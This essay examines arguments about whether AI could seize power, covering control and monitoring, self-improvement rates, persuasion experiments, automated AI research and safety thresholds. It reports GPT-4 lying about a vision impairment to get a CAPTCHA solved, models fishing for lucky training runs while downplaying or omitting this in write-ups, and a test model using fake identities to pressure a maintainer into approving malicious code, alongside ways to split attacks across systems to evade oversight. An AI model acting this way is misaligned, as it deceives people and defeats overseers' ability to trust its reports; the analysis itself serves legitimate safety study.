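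A system can also get an ability it lacks from others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. If hired help raised the success rate of the weak step in the five-step plan to 80%, the plan would succeed 65% of the time.

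Helpers can refuse, cheat or go to the police. If a plan needs ten people and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 35%. Relying on helpers works best when each task looks innocent, as solving a CAPTCHA does, or when people want the system to succeed. The weakest-step argument is therefore fairly strong against a secret plan to seize power, but much weaker against a process like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which companies and governments willingly provide whatever their AI systems lack.

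### An opponent with institutions and tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have roughly the same bodies and brains as prehistoric ones, but knowledge and technology let us alter the planet's climate. They say we are already "superintelligent" by prehistoric standards. On their view, people can keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful by controlling what it has access to. They favor familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the permissions its task requires.

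The obvious reply is that a system good enough at hacking, persuasion and making money won't stay within its permissions, because these are ways of getting power that nobody has granted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have less of an advantage here than people fear. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

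Companies also already give AI agents a good deal of access. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, says that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened each of their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control, which has to keep working as the number of agents grows.

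Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a different objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They accept that AI will far exceed people at well-defined tasks with quick feedback, but argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra information processing to help much with plans that take years. For example, if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times as accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Barak and Edelman also note that successful leaders are not usually the most intellectually gifted people. They conclude that people who use AI tools for short-term tasks could compete successfully against an AI that pursues long-term goals.

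Current systems are far from planning over years. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest tasks that METR could then measure. But an actor may not need a long-term plan if it has a small advantage in many short contests. An actor with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. And Barak and Edelman's proposed defense works only if people can trust their own AI tools. If those tools have the same unintended goals as the system they are meant to resist, people have to manage without them.

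Both objections replace the usual opponent, a single brilliant person, with humanity as a whole, including its armies, courts, banks, security companies and AI systems. A machine could outdo every individual and still lose to humanity as a whole. For example, the Go expert who beat KataGo without a computer's help had learned the method from another program's games. But humanity also has weaknesses that no individual has, because its members disagree and may take months to agree on a response to something that happens in an afternoon.

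### How quickly a lead could grow

Even a modest lead might become decisive if it let an AI improve itself faster than everyone else. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that research gets harder as it advances. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

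Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a system twice as capable works twice as fast. The first doubling of capability takes a year. Each later doubling takes k times as much work as the one before, but the system doing it works twice as fast, so it takes k/2 times as long.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first three doublings | Time for five doublings (32-fold) |
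|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1, 0.75 and 0.56 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 times | 1, 1 and 1 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years | 13.2 years |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but progress speeds up in the first and slows in the third. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about 21 doublings of chip density means each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last. By itself, that figure would put chips well above the first row. Thorstad can reply that the model is too generous, because a chip twice as dense doesn't make an engineer work twice as fast. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, and that shortages of other inputs can also hold research back.

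Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they want experiments. Thorstad is right that, without such experiments, nobody has shown an explosion would occur. But slow growth could still lead to a dangerous level of capability. In the third row, the system still becomes 32 times as capable, though people have 13 years to respond instead of three.

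How much a lead over rivals grows also depends on whether ability is one thing or many. Hanson thinks minds get most of their ability from a lot of accumulated content, so a single design insight wouldn't put one project far ahead. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, points to the small change that separated human brains from those of other apes. That change helped with everything from making spears to landing on the moon, although evolution hadn't selected humans for most of those tasks.

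Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on much of what determines the size of a winner's lead. They list factors that increase it, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that reduce it, such as information that leaks to competitors. Yudkowsky adds how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He also notes that an AI that took over poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

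The results for current models fit parts of both views. Their benchmark scores share a large general factor, which suggests that whatever makes them better at one task often helps with others. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, so general ability hasn't given either company a large lead. Yudkowsky could say that little can be learned from this competition about a system that improves itself and keeps the results, which nobody has observed.

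### Persuasion

The best evidence of a lead in one of Bostrom's domains concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

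The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 open to all except the random members of the public. The second group had been selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

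| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Across both experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's.

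The last row of the table explains much of the difference. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. The AI seems to win by delivering more information, so its advantage looks more like having more resources than having more skill. The advantage still matters in a real dispute, because nobody has to limit the AI and it can talk to millions of people at the same time.

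In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its effect went beyond survey answers. This doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, because giving to a children's charity costs the donor money but is hardly acting against one's own interests.

A system with a hidden purpose might have to work its arguments into conversations about other things. In these experiments each conversation was about a chosen policy or charity, so the results don't show how well that would work.

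The participants also heard only one side at a time. In an election or a boardroom, they would hear from rivals, colleagues and perhaps other AIs. The results show that AI is better than individual experts at changing someone's mind in a text conversation, but Bostrom's standard also depends on how well a society resists, which no experiment has measured.

### AI research

Research on AI matters more than other domains for the conversion argument, because success there could improve every other ability. It is also closer to several domains than to one. Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

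Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale of this kind. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. One instance of Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and another rated how automated it was. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% and worked fully autonomously on none. Because Anthropic's own models rated their own contribution, the figures are better evidence of a rapid increase than of the exact level.

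A version of the weakest-step argument also applies to speed. If each part's share of the work is also its share of the time, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of 90% of the work would make the whole 1.8 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would limit the speedup to a factor of ten.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the results of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

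The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The ratio also depends on every point on the index being an equal step, which benchmark scores alone can't establish. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

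Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders must take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

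Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training. It compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one ignores that its method made training much slower. That improvement seems to have come from earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

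Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. So a person would have to check everything they reported. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still didn't match it.

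Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that most tests of automated research overstate progress because they include only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

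Three research projects are a small sample, and models have been improving quickly. Still, the failures are compatible with METR's estimate. At Anthropic, people choose the questions and judge the results, while Claude does much of the work in between. AI can therefore speed up AI research a good deal while it is still poor at some necessary steps, as long as people do those steps. People can also slow the process down because it depends on them, but they would lose that ability if AI learned to do the remaining steps.

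### Limits for each domain

AI developers already assess danger separately by domain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each domain, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. For self-improvement, High means that the model's effect would be like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets its own critical levels for domains including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research.

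This approach needs no overall ranking of models, but someone has to choose the domains. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the 2025 revision of its framework, a few months before Google added harmful manipulation to its own. A model with the lead in persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found would therefore raise a question under Google's framework but not under OpenAI's.

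Someone also has to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as summarized by Benzinga (2026), said AI made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

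AI could also speed up research substantially before reaching the threshold of full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for an argument that overlooked this possibility. If people keep supplying the steps that AI can't do, progress could become dangerously fast while AI is still unable to do research on its own.

Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a theft requires both breaking into a bank's computers and persuading an employee to approve a transfer, and a framework sets the limit for each at a 60% success rate.

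| System | Breaking in | Persuading the employee | Chance of the theft | Over a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 90% | 10% | 9% | Yes |
| A generalist | 55% | 55% | 30% | No |

The framework stops the specialist but allows the generalist, even though the generalist is more than three times as likely to succeed. Lowering both limits to 50% would stop the generalist, but also many systems that are good at only one of the two tasks and could not carry out the theft.

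Something like this combination has already appeared in a test. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attack needed two different abilities, writing malicious code and deceiving the person who reviews it. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

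Developers can test combinations directly by asking a model to attempt a whole task, such as the theft, in a safe simulation. The weak step then lowers the score, as it should. They can't test every combination, because even ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A thief could also combine abilities from different systems, using one company's model to break in and another's to write to the employee, and each company would see only its own part of the plan.
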